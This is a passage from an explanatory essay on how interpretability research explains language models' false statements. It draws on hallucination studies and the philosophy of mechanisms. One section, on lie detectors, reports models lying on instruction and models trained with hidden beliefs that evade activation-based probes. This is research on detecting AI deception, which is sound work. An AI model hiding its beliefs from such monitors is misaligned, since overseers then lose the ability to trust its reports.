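# What counts as identifying the mechanism behind a model's false statements

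## What it means to explain a model's false statements by a mechanism

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination when it is not meant to mislead. A statement is a lie when it contradicts what the model represents as true and misleading the reader serves some goal or instruction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal workings, sometimes claim to have found the mechanism behind hallucination or deception, and some claim that a single mechanism accounts for many kinds of falsehood. Whether to believe these claims depends on the experiments and on what calling something a "mechanism" implies. Philosophers of science have argued about what the term implies since the 1990s, mostly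 in relation to biology and neuroscience.

### One wrong answer, three explanations

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked a question whose correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model began its response with "Mos", the start of a different answer, most likely "Moscow". Why did it produce "Mos"?

One possible explanation of a false statement is that training rewarded guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives no credit for blanks, so guessing is always the better strategy. Another possible explanation is that the probability went to the wrong word. In one example, Yeom and colleagues found that about half of the model's probability was on beginnings of the right answer, but it was split among several spellings, so "Mos"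 was more probable than any one of them. A third is that certain neurons were active. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict, well above chance, which trivia answers will be false.

Only the reply about probability rests on a measurement of this particular answer. The other two come from work on other questions, so here they are only candidates. All three could be true together. Training could have left the model with a tendency to guess, which showed up as activity in certain neurons, and that activity could have helped make "Mos" the most probable option. The problem comes when someone calls one of these replies *the* mechanism, and understanding why requires a rough idea of what goes on inside a model.

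### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. In the Saint Basil's case, "Mos" had a probability of 0.312, "Saint" 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. The right answer had a total probability of 0.501, but greedy decoding picked "Mos" because it compares individual tokens without grouping those that mean the same thing.

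The model computes these probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. One small model discussed below has 28. At each token's position, a layer receives a long list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. These numbers are the model's activations, and a neuron is a single entry in such a list. Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information from one token's position to another, so that information about a name near the beginning of a question is available at the end. Its feed-forward part (also called an MLP) processes the information at each position separately.

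Most neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers therefore often study directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons, hoping that a direction will match a single concept. They call an internal unit of this sort a "feature" if it responds to something a person can recognize.

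Training sets the parameters of all this machinery in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant, and its most relevant part here is instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, show the difference with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the question as a chat user would, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

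### Tools for looking inside

Five terms recur in nearly every study of a model's interior.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the answer the model is giving is false. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the analogy of throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could decode the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

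To find out what a model actually uses, researchers have to interfere with it. *Ablation* means removing or silencing a component to see how the output changes. *Steering* means adding to a component's activity, or scaling it, to push the output in a chosen direction. *Activation patching* means copying a component's activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the answer depends on.

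Such experiments often aim to find a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. Mueller and colleagues caution that a list of influential components does not yet explain how they produce the behaviour. They also observe that the field uses the word "mechanism" loosely. Writers on causality mean a causal chain from an input to an output, but many interpretability studies do not use that stricter definition.

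### Prior causes and inner workings

In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways to explain an event. An *etiological* explanation traces the causes that led to the event, while a *constitutive* explanation shows what the event consists of as it happens.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, illustrates the difference between etiological and constitutive explanation with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone touches it on the head. An etiological explanation cites the evolution of the species and the development of the individual worm. A constitutive explanation describes how the worm's body turns the touch into movement. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, convert the pressure into an electrical signal. The signal passes through networks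 of neurons, with the help of chemical messengers such as glutamate, to the VA and DA motor neurons, which work the muscles that move the worm backward. Biologists can now explain this whole process.

The second story describes a mechanism. Craver and colleagues define a mechanism, in a deliberately minimal way, as a collection of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Here the phenomenon is the worm's reversal, which begins with a tap and ends with backward movement. The components are the parts, with their activities, that take the worm from the tap to the backward movement. Many things inside a worm, even vital ones, are not components in this sense, and philosophers have developed formal criteria for deciding which parts are.

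Craver and colleagues insist that, under this definition, there is no mechanism of the worm or of its nervous system, only mechanisms *for* things the worm does. Similarly, "the mechanism of a language model's false statements" does not refer to anything until someone specifies which outputs are in question and which inputs they respond to.

Salmon's distinction resolves most of the disagreement over "Mos". The reply about rewards for guessing is etiological, since training was over before anyone asked the question. The reply about neurons is only the start of a constitutive explanation, because neurons that predict false answers may not help to produce them. The reply about probabilities is harder to classify. Millière and Buckner warn against a "Re-description Fallacy", in which someone redescribes a model's behaviour in terms of next-token prediction and takes this for an explanation.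 Reporting that "Mos" was the most probable token comes close to that, since greedy decoding picks the most probable token by definition. But the measurement by Yeom and colleagues counts against the obvious guess that the right answer was simply missing. It also raises the more specific question of why "Mos" got 0.312 when no spelling of the right answer got more than 0.244. What happened in the layers to cause this is still unknown.

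Lindsey and colleagues give both kinds of explanation for one false statement. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. The etiological explanation is that pre-training rewards plausible completions, and this was a plausible one. The constitutive explanation covers why the model didn't decline to answer. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate the suppressing features, though weakly, so the model answered. When the researchers inhibited the suppressing features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough inhibition the model declined.

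This is about as close to the worm as work on false statements in a commercial model has come, but it still falls some way short. Lindsey and colleagues report that their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and infer that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

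Etiological and constitutive explanations do not compete, but each can raise problems for the other. Gao and colleagues trace their neurons to pre-training, because the same neurons also predict false answers in base models. Yeom and colleagues emphasize instruction tuning. They measured the probability of the wrong token in cases where the first token was wrong although the right answer had substantial probability. In base models it was about 0.30 regardless of size, while in instruction-tuned Qwen models it rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest. Both groups may well be right, if pre-training supplies a disposition that instruction tuning then sharpens. But anyone who claims they found the same mechanism has to explain how two such different stages of training could both be decisive in its history.

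### What a wrong identification costs

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because someone who knows which parts are responsible for a phenomenon knows where to act on it. This matters to engineers, who will intervene in the wrong place if they have identified the wrong parts.

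In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step they gave it a list of the actions the page allowed, and they counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations, typically attempts to use a search box that the page did not have.

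To find the components responsible, the researchers disturbed one component at a time at steps where the model had acted correctly, amplifying each feed-forward layer tenfold and adding noise to each attention head. Some disturbances produced invalid actions, but these were garbled strings of characters, whereas the natural errors were well-formed references to things that weren't there. A repair aimed at the components the test identified fixed 4.4% of the hallucinations and spoiled 3.5% of the valid actions. The best of many other combinations fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations, and most of its components had looked unimportant when disturbed alone. The test therefore showed which components can break the model, but not which ones make it refer to search boxes that don't exist.

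Steering did far better in a study by Aghzal and colleagues. They trained a probe to predict hallucinations before the model produced its first token, and it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of hallucinations and broke 7% of valid actions. At the proportions in their data, that would fix roughly 28 of every 100 actions and break about 5, which many engineers would accept. Yet the direction lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions. A repair can therefore work in one format even if nobody has identified the mechanism, so its success is weak evidence that the mechanism has been found.

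Lie detectors face the same problem, with higher stakes. Most of them are probes, and a probe will pick up anything that correlates with truth in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on examples where those correlations break. The paper counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would consistently say as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a role. One test asks "What is 7+6?" and instructs the model to answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which disobeys the instruction, and a false one as "[11]", which obeys it. A probe that has learned to track obedience will score the false answer as more truthful. The other tests separate truth from how probable a response is, and from what a character in the prompt believes. Each of the eight probes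 failed at least one of the three tests.

Such a probe detects disobedience, so it would miss the lies of a model that was instructed to lie, because lying is then the obedient response. This does not seem to be a flaw of probes in general, since von Klinski and colleagues trained a new one on simple facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests.

That is encouraging, but models that have learned to hide what they believe may be harder to catch. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs and tested four lie detectors on them. When models lied because of a prompt, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of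 0.82. Cooney attributes this partly to how the models were checked, which favoured beliefs that show in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Questions to put to a claimed mechanism

Readers can ask the following questions about any claim to have found the mechanism behind a model's false statements. The order matters because a vague answer to an early question tends to make the later ones unanswerable.

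1. Which false statements is the mechanism supposed to explain? A search box that isn't there, a wrong trivia answer and a lie told on instruction may have little in common beyond being untrue.
2. Does each proposed component belong to the mechanism, or does it merely accompany the false statements, or keep the model running in general?
3. What did the researchers do inside the model, and did their interventions produce and remove the same kind of false statement that occurs naturally?
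4. At what level does the explanation sit? Training incentives, an algorithm, a circuit and a set of neurons can all figure in a true account of one answer, but evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.
5. If two studies turn up different circuits, are these two mechanisms, or one mechanism under two descriptions?
6. How large a share of the stated false statements does the mechanism account for, and does the remainder need a mechanism of its own?

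## Stating which false statements the mechanism is supposed to explain

Craver and colleagues insist that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. This matters because no experiment could count against a claim that doesn't specify what the mechanism explains. Suppose a team claims that a group of neurons is the mechanism of hallucination, and a critic finds a false answer the model gave while those neurons were inactive. If the team never defined hallucination, it can reply that this answer was something else, perhaps a misreading of the question. It can give the same reply to every other counterexample.

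Definitions of "hallucination" vary enough that the word alone doesn't specify which false statements a mechanism is supposed to explain. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers on text models from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. In 35% of them the word meant a confident or plausible error, and in 40% it meant any factual error, however hesitantly expressed. Another 21% used it for output that departs from a supplied document, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. They also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had made the distinction in their own work.

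### Six kinds of false statement

A careful statement of the phenomenon needs at least the following distinctions.

| Kind | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | A user asks who won an election that took place after the model's training data ends, and the model names a winner. | No rewording of the question brings out the right answer, except by luck. |
| Fact known but not retrieved | The model can say where Oasis played their first gig, but names another band when the question is who played their first gig at that club. | A different question brings out the right answer. |
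| False premise accepted | A user asks about the feathers of cats, and the model describes them. | The error starts in the question. |
| Answer changed to please | The model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model gives up its answer. | The model was right until the user objected. |
| Role played on instruction | A user asks for a speech by a medieval astronomer, and the model writes that the Sun circles the Earth. | The user knows that this is a role. |
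| Lie | A model with instructions to sell a car tells the buyer it has never been in an accident, although the instructions mention one. | The model represents the truth, and misleading the buyer serves a goal. |

The Oasis case comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The cat feathers and the abandoned answer come from Gao and colleagues.

Some of these kinds need dividing further. Gao and colleagues also asked models who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine they had made up. There was no fact to learn, so the only good response is to say so. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built 3,000 questions of this sort, about invented entities, events after the end of training, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document given to the model. They scored 14 models on declining to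 answer, avoiding flat falsehoods, and giving well-judged confidence. The combined scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could read off a value when the document did contain it.

The word "dishonest" can also mislead. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for hallucinations that do not match the model's own knowledge. The Oasis error is dishonest in that sense, though nothing suggests that misleading anyone served a purpose. Someone who reads about a mechanism for "dishonest" answers may well think of the car seller, but claims about lies need separate evidence.

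Some of the six kinds of false statement may share a mechanism. Gao and colleagues argue that the same neurons push models towards accepting false premises and towards giving up correct answers. They could make this case only because they measured the two behaviours separately.

### Errors that rewording corrects

The hardest of these distinctions to draw from outside the model is between a fact it never learned and a fact it failed to retrieve. Kim and colleagues draw it by asking each question repeatedly in different ways. They gave two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They combined up to 30 paraphrases of each question, none of which added hints, with several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and with five decoding settings, ranging from greedy decoding to fairly random sampling.

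They then sorted the questions that the model had got wrong in their original form:

- If any condition produced the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah.
- If the model was wrong under every condition and never expressed doubt, the error is a "confabulation".
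- If the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once, the case is "expressed uncertainty", which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination.

The first two can be called correctable and persistent errors. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were correctable, 36% were persistent and 2% fell under expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Correctable errors rose to 64%, persistent errors fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

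Most of the persistent errors involved questions on which the model would express doubt if invited to. These errors can still do harm, because expressing doubt under one instruction is enough for the label, and the model may have asserted a falsehood under all the others.

The correctable share may also include lucky guesses, because one right answer is enough to count a question as correctable. On a typical correctable question, only 17% of the paraphrases got the right answer from Gemma, and 13% from Llama. A model picking at random among twenty plausible answers would be right at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Still, Kim and colleagues treat the persistent share as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since further paraphrases can only move questions out of that group, and this bound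 holds only if a right answer always shows knowledge.

The distinction between correctable and persistent errors helps predict which errors existing correction methods can fix. Kim and colleagues tested methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, giving them only the original questions. Of the errors they flagged, the methods fixed about 30% of the correctable ones and 4% of the persistent ones. This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that different mechanisms produced them. An error may be easier to fix when the model is close to giving the right answer, whatever caused the error.

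### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon and colleagues draw the same distinction but start by checking whether the model has stored the fact. An "empty shelf" is a fact the model never stored, and a "lost key" is one it stored but cannot access. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight answers per question, and graded more than four million answers in all.

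To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact. The model then had to continue the text, or answer a question about what came next. To find out whether it *knew* the fact, they took the text away and asked four questions: two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse, each pair in two phrasings. Writing *g(q)* for the share of gradable answers to question *q* that were correct, their definitions are:

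- The model has stored the fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the text.
- The model knows the fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

The strongest models in the study, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly. When they could "think", or write out intermediate text before answering, they still failed on 11–12%. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. A mechanism that explained every failure to recall a stored fact would therefore explain most of a large model's failures but few of a very small model's.

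Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored after one success, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 93% of the time, independently, would fail at least one question on about a quarter of the facts, and so would seem not to know them. But the definitions can't explain the whole pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, a small difference. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The same definition applied to both groups, so something makes rare facts harder to retrieve.

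The results of Kim and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues seem to conflict, but they can both be right because the two studies measured different things. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of phrasing, and none was significant. They compared the distribution of performance on questions close to Wikipedia's wording with the distribution on more natural versions. The distribution can stay the same if rewording corrects the answer to one question and makes the answer to another wrong. Kim and colleagues started from errors and counted every one that rewording corrected.

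The two groups also set different standards for knowledge. A Wikipedia passage gives the model about a hundred words of related text and a paraphrase gives it nothing new, so a fact could count as stored in one study and produce a persistent error in the other. Simhi and colleagues use a third standard, requiring the model to answer correctly and consistently when asked directly before they look for other prompts that make it fail. Anyone who claims to have found the mechanism of "errors despite knowledge" has to say which of these standards they are using.

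### How labels and filters shape the result

Before researchers look inside a model, they sort its answers into true and false and decide which ones to keep. These choices can determine much of the result.

Gao and colleagues looked for neurons that predict false answers by having each model answer trivia questions ten times. They used 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without refusing. They sensibly wanted to exclude random noise, but this filter also excludes most correctable errors. In the work of Kim and colleagues, a model gets a question with a typical correctable error right roughly 15% of the time. The chance of ten wrong answers in a row on such a question is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. The filter therefore removes about four out of five of these questions, while keeping every question that the model never gets right.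 (The comparison is rough, because Kim and colleagues varied the wording and Gao and colleagues repeated it.) As a result, the procedure mainly finds neurons that predict persistent error. However, Gao and colleagues also tested the neurons on single answers without the filter, and still correctly identified 70–84% of trivia answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing.

Refusals cause more confusion, because researchers disagree about how to classify them. Gao and colleagues leave them out. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting hallucinations, counts them as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a new detection method, groups them with correct answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-tested the neurons of Gao and colleagues but counted refusals as wrong. A question that the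 model declined ten times would enter their data as a hallucination, so the two studies examined slightly different phenomena.

A component that only makes the model decline to answer would look like part of the mechanism of hallucination if refusals count as errors, and like a safeguard against hallucination if they count as correct. Existing detectors show a bias of this kind. Kim and colleagues examined seven uncertainty-based detectors, which on average gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty (0.61), compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for correctable ones.

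Which statements count as false also depends on the rule for judging answers. Yeom and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues use substring matching, which accepts an answer if it contains the exact text of a listed correct answer. This is easy to apply and usually works on short answers, but it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the listed answer is "Paris", it accepts "not Paris but Lyon" and rejects "the French capital".

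*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much a poor rule can matter by examining a cruder rule, word overlap with a reference answer. On 200 answers, chosen to include cases where the rules disagreed, word overlap scored only 0.142 for agreement with human judges, while a language model acting as judge scored 0.723. One detector, tested on answers from the model Mistral 7B, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the labels came from the model judge instead of word overlap, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Answer length alone often did as well as sophisticated detectors. A search for neurons that predict word-overlap labels could therefore easily find neurons that track answer length.

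### One dataset, one mechanism or two

An invented example shows how these choices combine. Suppose a model faces 300 questions, and we know exactly what happens inside it:

- On 100 questions it never learned the answer. Component A makes it answer anyway, and it is wrong every time.
- On 100 questions it knows the answer, but component B favours a more famous name. It is wrong on 70% of tries.
- On 100 questions it always says "I don't know".

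Four teams study this model, differing only in how many times they ask each question and how they handle refusals. A team that asks ten times keeps only the questions the model got wrong every time, which leaves about 3 of the 100 questions in the famous-name group (0.7 to the tenth power is 0.028).

| Tries per question | Refusals | "Hallucinations" in the data | Due to A | Due to B | Refusals |
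|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | left out | 103 | 97% | 3% | – |
| One | left out | 170 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Ten | count as errors | 203 | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| One | count as errors | 270 | 37% | 26% | 37% |

The team in the top row will report that hallucination has a single mechanism, citing an impressive figure of 97%. The next team will report two mechanisms. The third will report a different two, because B has almost disappeared and whatever produces refusals has replaced it. All four teams studied the same model and measured correctly. Whether to split a mixed class like this is a further question, but a team can't raise it if the filter has already removed one of the parts.

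### The exact form of a single-mechanism claim

A claim that can be tested has the following form:

> In [these models], [this mechanism], described at [this level], accounts for [this share] of [these false statements], rather than [a true answer or a refusal].

The description of the false statements should state their kind, the source of the questions, the rule for judging answers and any filter used. The level might be a circuit or a set of neurons, for instance.

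The contrast matters because "why did the model say this?" can mean "why this instead of a refusal?" or "why this instead of the correct answer?" When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, the weakness of the "can't answer" features explained why the model gave a title instead of declining, but not why it gave that title instead of a correct one. If the model never learned a fact, it could hardly have given the true answer, so the natural contrast is a refusal. For a fact that the model learned but failed to recall, both contrasts make sense. A claim that covers both kinds of error without stating its contrast may answer a different question for each.

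*Coverage* is the share of the stated class of false statements that the mechanism accounts for. A detector's accuracy is not a substitute for it. Suppose a set of neurons is used to classify answers, half of them true and half false, and gets 80% right. It could identify every false answer but mislabel 40% of the true ones, or identify only 60% of the false answers and label all the true ones correctly.

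The share of errors a mechanism explains also depends on which errors are counted. A mechanism that explained every persistent error in the study by Kim and colleagues, and no others, would explain 36% of the errors under instructions that asked only for an answer. The same mechanism would explain 4% once a single instruction allowed for doubt.

If a report leaves the blanks empty, readers can mistake a modest claim for an ambitious one. A weak version might be that, in six open models, a small set of neurons contributes to the models giving wrong answers rather than right ones to some of the trivia questions they always get wrong. A strong version would be that, in language models generally, one mechanism produces most false statements, whatever alternative they are compared with. Both can be shortened to "researchers find the mechanism behind hallucination", which most people will take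 to mean the strong version. Evidence for the weak version does little to support the strong one.

Because abstracts are short, they can make a mechanism seem to explain more false statements than it does, even when no one is exaggerating. Yeom and colleagues write that their results "identify a single mechanism", in a paper whose title describes hallucination as commitment failure. They analysed failures in which the model assigned the right answer a substantial probability but still answered incorrectly. These made up between 16% and 47% of the errors, depending on the model. In every instruction-tuned model they tested, more than half of the hallucinations were of another kind.

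## When a part counts as belonging to a mechanism

Once researchers have specified which false statements their claim covers, they must decide which parts of the model belong to the mechanism. Many neurons are active whenever a language model gives a false answer. Some help to produce the answer, some only respond to whatever produces it, and some are needed for any answer, true or false.

Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and the parts that belong to it *constitutive relevance*. They have argued for nearly twenty years about how to test for it. Experiments on language models can go wrong in the same ways as the tests philosophers have proposed.

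### Changing the part and changing the whole

The best-known test comes from Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Neuroscientists often combine two sorts of experiment. In a bottom-up experiment they interfere with a part and observe the whole, and in a top-down experiment they set the whole going and observe the part. Under Craver's criterion, *mutual manipulability*, a part that passes in both directions belongs to the mechanism. As Craver and colleagues restate it, three conditions are jointly sufficient:

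- The component is a part of the whole.
- Some change to the part's activity changes the activity of the whole.
- Some change to the activity of the whole changes the part's activity.

In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel (2018) applies this to a mouse in a Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. The candidate component is the mouse's hippocampus, which generates maps of the space. If researchers interfere with the hippocampus, the mouse may take longer to find the platform. If they put the mouse into the pool at a different spot, the hippocampus will represent different things.

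Craver wanted both directions in order to exclude two kinds of non-component. A *sterile effect* is something the mechanism produces that contributes nothing to the phenomenon. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a mental task, but Craver argues that it is not a component because preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing the task. A *background condition* is something the phenomenon depends on but does not affect. A person needs a beating heart to complete a word from its first few letters, but changing how they complete the word does not change the heartbeat.

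| Does changing the part change the whole? | Does changing the whole change the part? | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hippocampus of a mouse finding the platform | Component |
| No | Yes | Blood flow during a mental task | Sterile effect |
| Yes | No | Heartbeat during word completion | Background condition |
| No | No | Stomach of a mouse finding the platform | Irrelevant |

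The verdicts on blood flow and the heartbeat are less certain than they look in the table. Craver's explicit rule for declaring a part irrelevant applies only when both tests fail, as with the stomach, so Craver and colleagues treat a part that passes only one test as undecided. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver's book rules out blood flow because it fails one test, and that Craver repeatedly promises there to separate components from everything else. They seem to be right about how Craver used the test. But treating such parts as undecided is safer when judging experiments, as the case of the kidneys below will show.

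### Why nobody can change only the whole

Craver meant "change" in a strict sense, which comes from the philosopher James Woodward. An *ideal intervention* on X with respect to Y is a cause, I, that meets four conditions:

- I causes X.
- I can take control of X away from X's other causes.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a path that avoids X.

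If Y changes under an ideal intervention on X, the change must be due to X. Suppose a doctor tests whether a pill lowers blood pressure, and tells everyone who gets the pill to lie down for an hour. This is not an ideal intervention, because lying down may lower blood pressure by itself. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it affects the outcome along more than one path, like a hand too large to press just one key.

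Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that every top-down experiment is fat-handed. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves at a touch. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The argument has four premises:

1. A whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes. If the leaf folds differently, something in the leaf is different.
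2. A whole and its parts are not cause and effect. They overlap in space and time, whereas a cause is distinct from its effect. (As the philosopher David Lewis observed, speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.)
3. An ideal intervention on the whole with respect to a part reaches the part only through the whole.
4. A part is a component only if some ideal intervention on the whole changes it.

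By premise 1, any cause of the folding, such as a touch, also changes something in the cells. It could do this by changing the folding, which then changes the cells, or by changing the cells, which then change the folding. Premise 2 rules out both, because a whole and its part cannot be cause and effect. So the cause must change the folding and the cells along separate paths, and by premise 3 this is not an ideal intervention. By premise 4, then, the cells are not components of the folding. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to the Mimosa, so no part is a component of anything.

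That conclusion is absurd, so we have to reject at least one premise. Premise 4 treats mutual manipulability as necessary for being a component, but Craver and colleagues insist that it was only meant to be sufficient. Dropping the premise avoids the absurdity, but leaves a sufficient condition that no part can meet. The philosopher Bert Leuridan instead rejects premise 2 and lets parts and wholes cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this blocks the argument. But it implies a loop in which part and whole affect each other instantaneously, which most philosophers who work on mechanisms won't accept.

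### Rescuing the criterion

In *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, Romero (2015) denies that parts and wholes causally affect each other and accepts that experiments on mechanisms are fat-handed. In Krickel's reconstruction, a component is a part that meets two further conditions: every intervention on the phenomenon also changes some component, and every intervention on this part also changes the phenomenon. Krickel objects that the second condition is too strong, because if different parts can do the same job, researchers can change one of them without changing the phenomenon.

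Krickel's own answer is to divide the phenomenon into stages. The mouse's entry into the pool comes before the activity in its hippocampus and can cause it, and that activity can in turn affect when the mouse finds the platform. The whole search cannot cause the activity, because the activity is part of the search. For Krickel, a part is a component if an earlier stage of the phenomenon causes its activity and its activity causes a later stage. The stomach meets neither condition, unless, Krickel adds, this particular mouse has a weak stomach that growls when the mouse moves fast and disturbs its movements.

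This seems the right solution because it fits what experimenters do. They touch the plant and watch what happens next, rather than folding a leaf "as a whole". Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already argued that many relations between mechanisms and their parts are causal once interventions are properly understood, and Craver's revised criterion builds on that work.

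### Matched interlevel experiments

In 2021, Craver and colleagues redescribed a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, such as the tap on the worm's head and the movement backward. A top-down experiment then changes only the input, which is no harder than any other causal experiment. They call the new criterion *matched interlevel experiments*. Four results are jointly sufficient to show that a part belongs to the mechanism:

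1. Inhibit the part. When researchers supply the input but prevent the part's activity, the output changes or does not occur. For example, they silence the ALML touch neuron, tap the worm's head, and the worm does not reverse.
2. Stimulate the part. When researchers trigger the part's activity directly, the output occurs. They deliver current to the neuron, and the worm reverses.
3. Run the phenomenon and record the part. When researchers supply the input and the output follows, they also detect the part's activity. They tap the head, and the neuron fires as the worm reverses.
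4. Match the activities. What researchers inhibit or stimulate is the same kind of activity as what they record when the phenomenon runs, and the two overlap in range.

The fourth result, the *matching condition*, is new. Craver and colleagues add it because the other results can mislead in two ways. Suppose a touch makes a worm's neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. The touch and the experimenter both activate the neuron, but they produce different patterns of firing, so the experiment does not show that the bursts make the worm turn.

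The mismatch can also be quantitative. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies. Both causal relations are real, but brushing the head can't kill the neuron because brushing never makes it fire that fast.

Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say in general when two activities are of the same kind, or how far their ranges must overlap. This makes it hard to apply the matching condition to some experiments on language models. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had to use interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline a question. Whether this violates the condition depends on how much overlap the condition requires.

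These four conditions concern evidence. Craver and colleagues give a separate account, *causal betweenness*, of what makes a part a component. A part's activity lies causally between input and output if the input helps to produce the activity and the activity helps to produce the output. An activity can help to produce an outcome even while making it less likely. Wesley Salmon's objection to purely statistical definitions involved a ball that goes into the goal off the referee's head. Hitting the referee probably made a goal less likely, but it was still one of the steps between the kick and the goal.

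### Components that the experiments miss

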